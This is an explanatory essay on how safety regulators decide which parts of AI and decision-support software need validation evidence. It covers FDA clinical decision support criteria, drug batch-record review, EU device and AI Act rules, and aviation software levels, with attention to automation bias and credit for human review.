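# How safety regulators decide which parts of an AI decision-support system must be validated

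## What a validation boundary is and why decision support makes it hard to draw

Software now advises professionals on decisions that can injure people, such as whether a shadow on a scan needs a biopsy or whether a batch of medicine is fit to sell. Safety regulators require evidence that software that affects safety does its job, and producing that evidence is called validation. They require extensive validation for the program that steers a radiotherapy beam but none for a hospital's payroll program. The validation boundary is the line between the parts of a system that need validation evidence and the parts that do not.

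Decision-support software gives a professional information or a recommendation and leaves the decision to that person. Some or all of the software often falls outside the validation boundary, on the reasoning that the person who makes and signs the decision should catch its mistakes. This reasoning is easier to accept when the user can recompute the program's answer in a minute than when an AI assistant has processed several hundred pages the user has not read.

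### Verification, validation, qualification and certification

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) distinguished verification from validation in its *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002). Verification checks that the output of a development step meets its written specification, so a program can pass even if the specification is bad. Validation also requires objective evidence that the specification fits the users' needs and the intended use, and that the software can meet it consistently.

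Qualification mostly concerns equipment. ISPE's *Glossary*, from a professional society for pharmaceutical engineers, defines it as proving and documenting that equipment is properly installed, works correctly and leads to the expected results. It treats qualification as one part of validation. The European Commission's *Annex 15* (2015), part of the EU's manufacturing rules for medicines, divides qualification into stages that cover design, installation, operation and finally performance under normal working conditions. Aviation has a narrower term, tool qualification, for evidence that a software tool can be trusted with a task whose output nobody will fully check. Usage can vary even within one industry. GMP Publishing's *How is process validation differentiated from other elements of quality management* notes that German legislation limits "validation" to processes and working procedures,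 while the glossary to the EU guidelines applies it to equipment too. Certification is formal acceptance, by an authority or someone it authorises, that a product meets the rules.

FDA's *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026) gives the example of a medical device maker that uses an off-the-shelf spreadsheet to record times and temperatures from a curing process. For that use, assessing the vendor and installing and configuring the program may be enough. If the maker adds a custom formula that calculates statistics from the readings to monitor whether the process is still performing, the maker may have to do further validation of its own.

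Suppose the specification for the formula asks for the mean temperature over half an hour. Verification means entering known readings and confirming that the formula returns the right mean. Validation means asking whether the mean would reveal a bad cure. It might not, because a part that spent ten minutes much too cold and ten minutes much too hot can still have a perfect average. Qualification would establish that the correct version is installed on the plant's computer and works properly at the extremes of the temperature range. Certification does not apply to the spreadsheet, because an authority accepts the finished device. Returning the same mean every time does not validate the formula. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026), a framework for deciding how AI may take part in safety-critical engineering work, distinguishes repeatability from validation.

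### Why there is a line at all

The spreadsheet program was the same in both cases, but its intended use determined whether it had to be validated. Intended use covers what the maker says the software is for, who uses it and under what conditions. For software that runs a factory, the manufacturer who puts it to work defines the use. FDA recommends assessing intended use feature by feature. Email, accounting, networking and user log-in software generally fall outside the validation requirement. Rented cloud storage may or may not need validation, depending on its use, but it does if the manufacturer keeps its official quality records there.

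How much evidence the parts inside the boundary need depends on the hazard, meaning the harm that a failure could lead to. The most obvious reason regulators don't demand full evidence for everything is cost. FDA calls its approach "least-burdensome" and requires no more validation than the risk justifies. More testing would not provide certainty anyway, because nobody can run even a moderately complex program on every possible input.

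Later changes add more work. After any change to software, even a small one, the developer has to re-establish that it is validated, because a local edit can have effects far away in the system. The FDA's 2002 guidance supports this rule with an analysis of 3,140 device recalls from 1992 to 1998. The agency attributed 242 of them to software failures, and in 192 of those the defect was introduced by a change made after the software first shipped. Aviation is similarly strict about its tools. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) describes invalidation as the default there. If the working environment of a qualified tool changes, the applicant has to show that the old evidence still applies, and if the tool itself changes, the applicant has to qualify it again as far as an impact analysis requires. Everything inside the boundary therefore needs continued work for as long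 as it is in use.

Expert time is limited too. FDA wants validation reviewed by people who did not design the software but know enough to judge it, and few firms have many such people. If they review the accounting system, they have less time for the sterilisation controls.

A human check can also move the validation boundary, or at least reduce the evidence required for software inside it. FDA gives two examples of software that orders materials and delivers them to the production floor. In the first, a qualified person checks the materials before use. If the software sends the wrong ones, that person should reject them, so the failure should not foreseeably compromise safety and the manufacturer can rate the risk as intermediate. In the second, the software also does the checking, with no human review before use. The risk is then high, and the evidence has to match the possible harm to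 a patient. The first example gives credit for human review, meaning that less evidence is required on the assumption that a person will catch the system's errors. The credit seems justified here because the checker examines the materials directly and doesn't rely on the software to identify them.

### Who draws it

In most sectors the manufacturer sets the validation boundary first and defends it afterwards. FDA holds the device manufacturer ultimately responsible for showing that software is validated, whoever wrote the code. For medical devices and medicines sold in the United States, FDA may disagree with the manufacturer's boundary, acting through separate centres for devices and for drugs. In Europe the Commission publishes the manufacturing rules for medicines, national inspectorates enforce them, and independent organisations called notified bodies assess most of the riskier devices.

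Aviation authorities get involved earlier, because an aircraft cannot enter service without their certificate. The Federal Aviation Administration in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency work largely from two industry standards, DO-178C for airborne software and DO-330 for the tools used to develop it. Industrial plant and machinery often have no single authority. Functional-safety assessors, some of them employed by private certification companies, judge whether a control system can be relied on to prevent an accident. They usually apply the international standard IEC 61508 or one derived from it.

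### An assistant that reads batch records

A drug factory makes its product in batches and keeps a record of each batch's weights, temperatures, times, laboratory results and any problems. The eCFR's *§ 211.192 Production record review* (the eCFR is the online edition of US federal regulations) requires people in the factory's quality control unit to review and approve all of these records before the batch leaves. The eCFR's *§ 211.22 Responsibilities of quality control unit* also gives the unit authority to approve or reject drug products and to review the records to make sure that no errors occurred or that any errors were fully investigated.

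If the unit adds an AI assistant, the assistant processes the whole record and recommends release or rejection, with reasons and links to the entries behind them. A quality officer then looks at the screen and signs. This is an advisory-only configuration, meaning the system can recommend but cannot act, so the batch stays in the warehouse until the officer signs. The officer is the named signer, an identified person whose authorised signature releases the batch and who is accountable for it.

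The assistant has six parts, and a conventional approach would treat them very differently.

| Part | What it does | Conventional treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Data feed | Copies readings, test results and deviation reports into the assistant | Validate |
| Model | Turns the record into a recommendation | Leave out, or test lightly, because the officer reviews the result |
| Displayed recommendation | Puts the model's output on the officer's screen | Verify that the text is complete and belongs to the right batch |
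| Cited evidence | Links each reason to entries in the record | Verify that the links open the right entries; leave their relevance to the officer |
| Signature step | Confirms who is signing and what they are signing | Validate |
| Stored record | Keeps the decision and the documents behind it | Validate |

The last two rows are the least controversial. US rules require validation of systems that manage electronic signatures or keep electronic records, and FDA lists what the evidence must establish, including accuracy, reliability and the ability to detect altered records. The data feed resembles the software for collecting and processing production data that the 2026 FDA guidance clearly places inside the boundary. That guidance covers the manufacture of devices, not drugs, although the agency's drug centre was consulted on it, so it serves here as a guide to how the regulator reasons.

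The same guidance's examples of high risk include software that determines whether a product is acceptable "with limited or no additional human awareness or review". The assistant doesn't fit that description because the officer reviews its output. But FDA also rates a function that determines acceptability before a human review as riskier than one that only collects data for the reviewer. On that reading, the officer's review reduces the evidence needed for the model but doesn't eliminate it.

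Manufacturers have practical reasons to keep all or nearly all of the AI outside the validation boundary. Conventional verification traces each piece of code back to a written requirement. Zietsman explains that this doesn't work for a trained model, because its behaviour comes from data and learned weights, which no requirements document specifies. The supplier of a hosted model can also change the model's weights or standing instructions whenever it chooses, as Drapeau (2026) observes in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, a trade-press article on drug manufacturing. A manufacturer that puts such a model inside the boundary must therefore re-examine it after changes that the manufacturer may never hear about.

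### The review may depend on the model

The case for leaving the model out therefore depends on how the officer works. If the officer reads the full record and reaches a view before opening the recommendation, the check is independent, much like the check on the delivered materials, but the assistant saves almost no time. If the officer starts from the recommendation and follows its links, the review is fast, but the model's output determines which parts of the record the officer sees. If the recommendation omits a temperature excursion on page 212, no link leads there, and every entry the officer does open will be in order. The argument for the boundary assumes that the officer reads the full record first, though the factory presumably bought the assistant to avoid that.

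A little arithmetic makes the dependence visible. Let *e* be the advice error rate, the share of recommendations that are wrong, and *d* the detection rate, the share of those wrong recommendations that the officer catches and corrects. The share of all batches on which wrong advice gets through is then

*e* × (1 − *d*).

Suppose, with invented rates, that a model is wrong on 50 of 1,000 batches and the officer catches 90% of the errors, so 5 get through. A better model is wrong on only 10, but its errors are so plausible that the officer catches 20% of them, and 8 get through. The detection rate, *d*, therefore depends on what kinds of mistake the model makes and how it presents them, as well as on the officer. A manufacturer that has not examined the model knows neither of these things about its mistakes, so giving credit for human review means assuming a high *d* without evidence.

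Automation bias is also a known reason to expect *d* to fall short. It is the tendency to follow automated advice when it is wrong (an error of commission) or to miss what the system leaves out (an error of omission). An officer makes an error of commission by following the assistant's recommendation to release even though the record shows a failed test. Missing page 212 is an error of omission. Tan, drawing on a 2010 review by the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, reports that the bias affects experts as well as novices and that training alone does not prevent it.

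FDA has already encountered an AI's error of omission in a drug factory. *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), an FDA warning letter of 2 April, went to a Michigan manufacturer of homeopathic products that had used AI agents to write its specifications, procedures and production records. Investigators found that the firm had shipped drugs without process validation, the evidence that a manufacturing process turns out consistent product. The owner replied that the AI agent had never told her the law required it. The letter attributes the gap to this omission and does not mention a false statement by the agent. The case is a weak test of human review because there was hardly any review for the AI to undermine. The inspectors also found insects and filth in the plant, and the quality unit had failed to ensure that anyone reviewed batch records before release.

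FDA told the firm that in future an authorised human in its quality unit must review and clear any output or recommendation from an AI agent. This is a sensible remedy for errors of commission, but it works against omissions only if the reviewer already knows what should be there. A person can check every sentence of a document, find each one correct and still not notice that a chapter is missing. Tan concludes more generally that a recorded human acceptance does not by itself establish that the accepted work is correct. Drapeau adds that the reviewer sees a model's finished output with no reliable record of how it was produced, and that the model sounds just as confident when it is wrong.

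Quality officers have always relied on other people's work, without repeating the laboratory tests or standing beside the mixing tank. They can rely on a laboratory result because someone has validated the test method and trained the analyst. Drapeau notes that the industry has long managed variable, fallible humans by qualifying them for particular tasks and monitoring how they do. These practices are a reason to examine the model too. European drafters seem to have seen the difficulty. Where a manufacturer has reduced its testing of a model because a human decides, PIC/S's *Annex 22*, a draft text on AI in drug manufacturing, would have it monitor the human's performance like any other manual process. Under such a rule, the manufacturer could still test the model lightly, but it would need evidence of the officer's performance.

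## Tests of intended use: when advice to a professional falls outside regulation

The batch-record assistant was a factory's internal tool, and the dispute was about how much evidence it needed. A company that sells decision support to US hospitals must first establish whether its product is a medical device. If it isn't, FDA's device rules do not apply, and the company does not have to give the agency any validation evidence, however many doctors follow the product's advice. Exempting a product because a professional reviews its advice is the most generous form of credit for human review.

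The *21st Century Cures Act*, which Congress passed in 2016, added section 520(o) to the main US food and drug statute. The section lists five kinds of software function that are not devices. Four are hospital administration, general wellness, electronic patient records, and the transfer and display of laboratory results. The fifth, section 520(o)(1)(E), covers some of the software that gives recommendations to health professionals. The exclusion applies to each function separately. If a product combines an excluded function with a regulated one, FDA may regulate only the latter, although it may consider how the excluded function affects the regulated one.

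FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January, sets out the agency's current reading of the section. It divides the section into four criteria, and a function must meet all four to fall outside regulation. The guidance is not binding, and a maker may use another approach that satisfies the statute.

### The four criteria

Criterion 1 concerns the input. A function fails if its maker intends it to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test on a sample such as blood, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as an electrocardiograph. An ordinary photograph counts as a medical image if the software analyses it for a medical purpose. A pattern is a series of repeated measurements, so a single glucose result from the laboratory passes while the stream from a continuous glucose monitor fails. FDA admits that there is a continuum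 between the two, and its examples from the middle are not easy to predict. Software that interprets a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry and suggests intravenous fluids passes. Software that estimates the size of a heart attack from repeated troponin readings over 24 hours fails. (Troponin is a protein that damaged heart muscle releases.)

Criterion 2 allows only inputs that FDA calls medical information, such as symptoms, test results, discharge summaries, clinical guidelines and published studies. A radiologist's written report qualifies, but the scan itself does not. The previous version, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022), limited patient information to the kind that clinicians would normally exchange when discussing a case. FDA now also accepts less familiar information if well-understood and accepted sources support its relevance to the patient's care.

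Under Criterion 3, the user must be a health care professional, which includes nurses, pharmacists and clinical social workers as well as doctors. Software that gives recommendations to patients or their carers is a device. The output must inform the professional's judgement without replacing or directing it. A list of treatment options for heart failure meets this requirement, as does a ranked list of treatments for arthritis. A "specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive" does not, with an exception that FDA added in 2026.

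Criterion 4 concerns human review. The maker must intend the professional to be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, and not to rely primarily on the recommendation. FDA holds that software for urgent decisions cannot meet this test, because the professional is unlikely to have time for the review. An alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is therefore a device even if it uses only ordinary chart data.

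None of the four criteria sets a minimum accuracy or depends on how badly a mistake could hurt the patient. One of FDA's examples of excluded software ranks chemotherapy drugs for cancer patients. It is excluded because the doctor can examine the studies behind the ranking.

### What flips FDA's paired examples

FDA illustrates the boundary with pairs of software functions that differ in one respect. In the best-known pair, software predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test for BNP, a hormone that rises when the heart is under strain. FDA does not intend to regulate this software, but it would if the software predicted the risk for the next 24 hours.

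The two predictions use the same inputs and could use much the same formula, but they differ in how soon the doctor must act. A doctor can leave a raised long-term risk until the next appointment but must act today on a high risk for tomorrow, and so may not stop to check the basis for the prediction. On FDA's reasoning, the 24-hour version therefore fails criterion 4. This reasoning uses the type of decision as a rough stand-in for the time available. A hospital cardiologist might have half an hour to think about a 24-hour prediction, while a family doctor might have two minutes for a long-term one.

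In another pair of examples, software takes a radiologist's written findings and drafts a summary for the report, including a specific diagnosis based on clinical guidelines. FDA does not apply device requirements to this software as long as a professional is meant to review, revise and finalise the draft. Software that analyses the image to produce the findings or make measurements is a device, even though the resulting sentence in the report may be identical. Anyone can check the summary against the radiologist's written findings, but checking the image analysis requires reading the scan again. Under Criterion 1, the image-analysis software is a device whether or not the radiologist would do that.

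FDA also describes software that takes a radiologist's reported findings on a suspected stroke patient and indicates whether to transfer the patient to a major stroke centre. This software is a device because the decision is urgent, even though its input is text written by a person.

| Function FDA does not intend to regulate | Change that makes FDA regulate it | What flips it |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term cardiovascular risk | Predicts risk in the next 24 hours | Urgency |
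| Summary of a radiologist's findings | Analyses the image itself | Input |
| Care pathway for chronic low back pain | Covers acute back pain after an injury | Urgency |
| Antibiotic suggestion from symptoms and history | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection | Input |
| Risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death during surgery or the hospital stay from near real-time measurements | Urgency and input |

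Evidence about performance does not change the result of any of these tests. Even if a maker showed that its 24-hour predictor is right more often than its long-term one, FDA would still regulate only the 24-hour version.

### What FDA changed in January 2026

The functions in the left-hand column belong to a category that did not exist in 2022. Each can produce a single recommendation, which would ordinarily fail criterion 3. FDA now says it will exercise enforcement discretion when only one option is clinically appropriate and the function otherwise meets all the criteria. The software is still legally a device, but FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements. The maker gets less security than it would from the statutory exclusion, because FDA can withdraw the policy by revising its guidance.

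FDA was much warier of single answers in the 2022 version. It warned that a user who receives one output, rather than a list, is more likely to accept it as correct without considering other information. It also classed any risk score for a specific disease as a specific output, so the long-term cardiovascular predictor would have failed the test. FDA dropped both statements from the 2026 text without giving a reason there. Experiments on automation bias bear directly on whether the warning was right.

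The condition that "only one option is clinically appropriate" also has a logical weakness, because whether it holds is often what the doctor wants the software to find out. If the software recommends one antibiotic and the patient needed another, the recommended option was not the only appropriate one. The condition for leaving the software unregulated then failed in just the case where regulation might have helped. A maker could perhaps establish the condition in advance for a narrow class of patients by citing a guideline that names a single treatment. This is harder for FDA's example of diagnostic software that presents one diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable", since the software itself may be estimating the probabilities. According to an article in the National Law Review, FDA has not explained how it will decide whether the condition is met.

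In 2022, FDA discussed time pressure and automation bias under criterion 3, and time pressure under criterion 4 as well. It has since moved both to criterion 4, where it considers the level of automation and the urgency of the decision when assessing whether a professional can review the basis for a recommendation. A version published on 6 January still referred to time-critical decisions under criterion 3. The National Law Review's article described this as a suspected oversight, and FDA deleted the reference on 29 January as a "minor correction". Several of FDA's examples of regulated software still cite "Criterion 3 or 4" for urgency.

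Lawyers disagree about whether it matters that FDA moved urgency from one criterion to another. JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* treats the move as expanding what professionals can use without the software counting as a device. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that FDA's approach to urgent decisions hasn't changed. Covington's view of urgency is more convincing, because a function must meet every criterion to avoid being regulated as a device. The expansion comes from FDA's new tolerance of software that gives a single answer, which didn't depend on the move. Covington adds that FDA still hasn't defined "time critical". The guidance's examples don't define it either, and they treat predicting a hospital admission for heart failure as urgent without giving a time horizon.

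According to Akin Gump's *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance* (2022), FDA's 2022 guidance significantly narrowed the exemption compared with the 2019 draft. The agency has therefore read the statutory test that Congress wrote in 2016 broadly, then narrowly, and has since moved part of the way back.

### What criterion 4 asks a maker to disclose

FDA recommends that the software or its labelling give the professional:

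- the purpose of the product, its intended user and the patients it is for;
- the medical information it needs as input, with instructions on how to obtain it, why it is relevant and how good the data must be;
- a plain-language account of how the developer built and validated the algorithm, covering the general approach, the data behind it and the results of clinical studies;
- for the individual patient, the relevant facts and any known gaps, such as missing or corrupted values.

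The data and study results are meant to let a doctor judge whether the algorithm suits their patients. For instance, a developer might have tested it mostly on men, or only at one hospital.

In 2022 FDA recommended a summary of the "logic or methods" behind the software's recommendations. It now recommends a summary of the general approach, at a level of detail that suits the user. This summary could include the logic or methods but does not have to. FDA also now warns against information overload and wants the information most relevant to the decision to come first. This is sensible, since a doctor is unlikely to read a long technical document between patients, but it also lets a maker disclose less about how the algorithm reaches its answers.

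When software applies a published guideline, disclosure can let doctors check the basis for a recommendation themselves, as Congress intended. FDA gives the example of a program that lists treatment options for end-stage kidney disease. The program identifies the guideline, describes how the patient's details match the criteria for each option, and indicates whether any expected input was missing. A doctor who doubts a recommendation can compare the patient's laboratory values with the guideline's criteria and see whether the recommendation follows.

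### Visible inputs and hidden reasoning

Suppose a neural network ranks three antidepressants for a patient and puts drug B first. The screen shows every input the network used, including the patient's age, diagnosis and previous medication, and all of them are correct. The maker also discloses that it trained the network on 200,000 patient records and that patients in a clinical study did better on the network's first choice than on usual care.

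Suppose also that drug B ranks highly partly because the clinics that prescribed it in the training data happened to treat milder cases. The doctor could not detect this even after verifying every input. The study is a reason to trust the network on average, but it does not show whether today's recommendation is one of the bad ones, so a doctor who acts on that average is relying on the network. The doctor can instead set the ranking aside and choose a drug from their own knowledge. That would be a good, independent decision, but it would not be a review of the basis for the network's recommendation, and the hospital would have little reason to buy the network.

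FDA's examples suggest that such a product would remain a device, because identifying its inputs is not enough. One example is software that also ranks treatments for depression, using a database of clinical studies, and clearly identifies the information it takes from the patient's record. FDA still regulates it because the user cannot get the full study reports and the software does not identify the studies that most closely match the patient. Another example suggests follow-up after a mammogram, using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. FDA regulates it partly because the doctor cannot learn which variables most influenced the recommendation. It is less certain how far this reasoning extends to modern AI, because the guidance mentions AI only once, in a list of possible approaches. FDA addressed generative AI devices separately in a discussion paper of August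 2026.

A language model complicates the test because it can supply a fluent rationale with citations. That rationale is also model output, and it may not describe the computation that produced the ranking. A defender could reply that a colleague's stated reasons may not be what led them to an opinion either, and a doctor can still weigh those reasons on their merits.

I think that reply would work for a short, closed argument, such as "the guideline recommends B after A has failed, and A failed in March".

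The doctor can check both halves in a minute, and if they are correct, it hardly matters how the model arrived at them. The reply fails when the rationale leaves something out, such as another drug on the patient's chart that interacts badly with B. FDA partly anticipates this, since it expects recommendations to rest on inputs that "do not omit material information". But, as with page 212 of the batch record, the doctor can confirm that nothing is missing only by reading the whole chart. Disclosure therefore makes independent review possible when the disclosed material is enough to reach the recommendation without the model and the doctor can quickly check that it is complete.

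### Software that enables review and doctors who do not review

Congress excluded software intended to enable a professional to review the basis of a recommendation, "so that it is not the intent" that the professional rely primarily on the recommendation. Both conditions concern what the maker intends, so a product can meet them even if no professional ever reviews the basis.

In the chemotherapy example, the maker supplies the full reports of the studies, summarises the strength of each one and identifies those that best match the patient. FDA adds that the intended user "is expected to have sufficient time and training" to assess them. If a ranking rests on twelve studies and each takes fifteen minutes to assess properly, the review takes three hours per patient. Most oncologists would presumably read only the summaries.

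The detection rate, *d*, depends on how often the review happens as well as on how good it is. Let *q* be the share of wrong recommendations whose basis the doctor actually reviews, *d*₁ the share of errors the doctor catches when reviewing, and *d*₀ the share caught at a glance. Then

*d* = *q* × *d*₁ + (1 − *q*) × *d*₀.

If a doctor reviews the basis in a quarter of cases, and catches 80% of errors when doing so and 20% otherwise (these figures are invented), then *d* is 35%. If the maker improved its explanations until a review caught every error, *d* would rise only to 40%. If the doctor instead reviewed half the cases with the same explanations, *d* would rise to 50%. The disclosures under criterion 4 mainly improve *d*₁. A shorter, clearer explanation may also encourage doctors to review the basis more often, but the maker doesn't have to find out whether it does.

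Usability testing is the nearest thing to such a requirement. FDA says developers may need it "in some cases" to evaluate whether they meet criterion 4. A usability test can show that doctors understand an explanation when they are asked to read it, but it provides little evidence about what they do when a clinic is running late.

Under section 520(o)(3), FDA can still treat an excluded software function as a device if it finds that using the function would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. It must consider how likely and how severe the harm would be, how far the software is meant to support clinical judgement, who will use it and where, and whether a professional has a "reasonable opportunity" to review the basis for its recommendations. These factors are much closer to actual practice than the four criteria are. However, the procedure is slow. FDA has to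 publish a proposed order with its evidence, allow at least 30 days for comment and then issue a final order that identifies the function. It would also have to gather that evidence without reports from the software's makers, since the device rules don't require them to submit any.

### How European law treats the same advice

The European Union regulates medical software more closely when a professional uses its output to make decisions. The Medical Device Regulation sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest to highest risk. Rule 11, as quoted by the Johner Institute, a German consultancy, places software in class IIa if it provides information "used to take decisions with diagnosis or therapeutic purposes". The class rises with the harm such a decision could cause, up to class III for death or an irreversible deterioration in health. From class IIa upwards, a notified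 body normally has to assess the manufacturer's evidence.

FDA's kidney-disease program, which US law excludes because the doctor can check it against the guideline, would therefore start in class IIa in Europe. The chemotherapy ranking might well be classed higher, since a poor choice of drug can kill. Software still needs a medical purpose to count as a device, and the maker's stated purpose matters as much here as in the United States. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2019-11* (2026), a guide for software companies, says that the outcome depends almost entirely on what the maker claims the software does, not on how it works.

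*Software as Medical Device* (Chatzidimitriadou, 2019) explained that most stand-alone medical software was in class I until Rule 11. The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), a body of national representatives that the Commission chairs, then read the rule so broadly in its draft guidance that the Johner Institute predicted the end of class I software. The guidance, MDCG 2019-11, is not legally binding. The group revised it in June 2025, and Sobande (2025), writing for the consultancy Emergo by UL, found useful clarifications but no substantive changes. The revision did add an example of class I software, which some consultants welcomed as settling the matter, but OpenRegulatory was unconvinced and still called the class I situation a mess.

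The EU's AI Act comes closer to the American idea that some assistance is too slight to regulate heavily. It imposes its main duties on "high-risk" AI, which a system can become in two ways: as part of a regulated product such as a medical device, or through a use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, education or access to essential services. Article 6(3) exempts some systems with a listed use. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, the system must meet one of four conditions:

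- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of a human activity that is already complete;
- it detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human assessment;
- it performs a task that prepares for an assessment.

The exemption does not apply to AI that is high-risk because it is part of a medical device, so it does not allow what Rule 11 rules out.

In May 2026 the European Commission published its reading of these conditions in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) reports that recruitment software can be high-risk even if it only supports a human recruiter. A system that organises CV information so that recruiters can search it is exempt. The Commission wants the conditions read narrowly, and Enzai, an AI governance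 company, quotes the overriding test that the system "should not materially influence the outcome of the decision". A maker cannot gain the exemption by splitting up its product. Cuatrecasas notes that a component of a larger system, including an agentic one, is not exempt if the joint output materially influences a decision about an individual. In Enzai's reading, a contractual restriction on use does not count if the maker's marketing contradicts it.

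US law lets software influence a decision heavily as long as the professional could check the basis for its advice, whereas Article 6(3) exempts software only if its influence is slight, whether or not anyone could check it. The European test is harder to satisfy as written, and it favours arrangements in which the person has already formed a view, like the quality officer who reads the whole record before opening the recommendation. But it can miss preparatory work that looks purely clerical and can still affect the outcome by leaving something out. If the CV organiser fails to extract a candidate's engineering degree, a search for engineers will not return that candidate, and the recruiter will never know there was a decision to make.

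These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus amendments, which were in force by late July 2026 according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), postponed the high-risk rules. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Commission planned to adopt final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026).

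### Whether the American exemption is a good bargain

The practical case for the exemption is that useful software reaches doctors sooner. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) predicts that the revised guidance will let more products onto the market without prior FDA review, and links it to the agency's wish for wider and faster adoption, especially of AI. Earlier access also has some safety value, because a doctor without a drug-interaction checker relies on memory, which no one validates. Such a checker needs constant updating as new interactions are discovered, and requiring new validation evidence for every update would probably leave doctors with older data.

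Another argument for the exemption is that doctors may already use their professional judgement when consulting a textbook that no regulator has cleared. A program that finds the right page of a guideline seems to differ from the textbook mainly in convenience. *The Challenge of Regulating Clinical Decision Support Software After 21st Century Cures* (2018), a law review article, notes that some of the software Congress excluded was arguably never FDA's to regulate, either because it did not fit the definition of a device or because the First Amendment protects it as speech. The exemption also gives makers a reason to be open, since they can avoid regulation only if they show their software's sources and methods.

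Critics saw the Act as a favour to industry. When the bill was before Congress, Citeline's *'Cures' Bill Circumvents FDA On Medical Software Regs* reported that medical software lobbyists were "delighted" with it. *The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016*, by the consumer group Public Citizen, called the Act a bad deal for patient safety that permanently weakened FDA's oversight. That criticism was of the whole Act, most of which has nothing to do with software, so it is weak evidence about this provision. *Clinical decision support* (2026), from the blog DocNotes, has a more specific objection. It accepts that clinicians should understand why software recommends something, but expects that in practice the quality of explanations will vary and automation bias will persist.

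The comparison to a textbook fits software that retrieves a guideline and shows how the patient matches it, because the doctor still does the reasoning or can easily redo it. It fits much less well when the software weighs the evidence for a particular patient and returns a single answer. FDA's 2026 changes exempt this kind of product. The exemption depends on doctors reviewing the basis for the answer often and well, but neither the statute nor the guidance requires anyone to measure whether they do.

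## Classification by consequence: how severity and an assumed human response set the evidence required

Aviation authorities start with the severity of a possible mistake, which FDA's four criteria for decision-support software don't consider. An aircraft maker first works out what would happen if each function failed, and the worst outcome determines how much evidence the software needs. The outcome often depends on how the pilots respond to the failure, so the classification can rely on an assumption about their response before anyone has tested any code.

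### From failure conditions to software levels

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) describes the method for large airliners in *System Design and Analysis* (2024). A maker may follow this guidance or use another approach that satisfies the rules. Under the guidance, the maker considers what would happen if each of the aircraft's functions stopped working or malfunctioned. Engineers call each such result a failure condition. The FAA sorts failure conditions into five classes by their effect on the aircraft, the people on board and the crew, and the more severe the class, the rarer the condition has to be.

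| Class | Typical effect | Allowed probability per flight hour | Software level | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | About 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Major | Significantly more work for the crew, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
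| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E | 0 |

The last two columns come from DO-178C, the industry standard for airborne software. In *Explicate ’78*, a NASA study for the FAA, Holloway and Graydon (2018) explain that the software's level follows from the worst effect its misbehavior could have on an aircraft. An objective is something the developer must show, for example that the software requirements properly reflect the requirements of the larger system. Rapita Systems, which sells software verification tools, lists the total number of objectives for each level.

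The number of objectives barely changes from level A to level C, then falls by 36 between C and D. A maker therefore saves the most work by showing that a failure would be minor rather than major. The difference between levels A and B is larger than their totals show, because at level A someone other than the author must do more of the checks. Software at level E has no objectives, so it falls outside the validation boundary. For equipment such as passenger entertainment, the FAA wants evidence only that it cannot interfere with important systems or endanger anyone on board.

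The objectives govern how carefully a team develops the software and do not measure how often it fails. According to the FAA, makers traditionally found design errors by testing a system exhaustively, which can still work for simple systems. For complex systems, they rely on a disciplined development process instead. Measuring the rate of the worst failures directly would be impractical anyway, because a single aircraft flying nonstop would need about 114,000 years to complete a billion hours.

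### Credit for the crew's response

The severity classes are defined partly by how well the crew can cope. A failure counts as hazardous if it leaves the pilots so overworked that they "cannot be relied upon to perform their tasks accurately or completely". In the milder classes, the pilots are busier but can still cope.

When a maker's safety case depends on the crew noticing a failure and dealing with it, the FAA expects the maker to verify that the system indicates the failure to the crew, that the crew will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to take the right action in time. The maker should consult pilots, engineers and human-factors specialists, and in complex situations may have to confirm their opinion in a simulator or in flight.

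If the indication is recognisable and the response does not overload the crew, the maker may treat the corrective action as "satisfactorily accomplished". The FAA does not ask for an estimate of how often crews would respond incorrectly, because it does not consider such estimates feasible at present. In effect, the analysis assumes a detection rate, *d*, of 100%.

FAA requires more evidence to give credit for a backup system than for a crew's response. Suppose a catastrophe requires both a system and its backup to fail, and the backup's failure can stay hidden between inspections. In one of FAA's examples, if there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the backup has already failed, the other failure may occur about once in a million flight hours, because the product is one in a billion. The backup allows the other failure to be a thousand times more frequent, and the maker has to support that factor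 with failure rates and inspection intervals. For a crew's response, the judgement of specialists can be enough for full credit. FAA does tell the maker to consider what happens if the crew act wrongly or not at all, and to change the task or the system if they could not cope. But the method doesn't allow partial credit for a crew that succeeds nine times out of ten.

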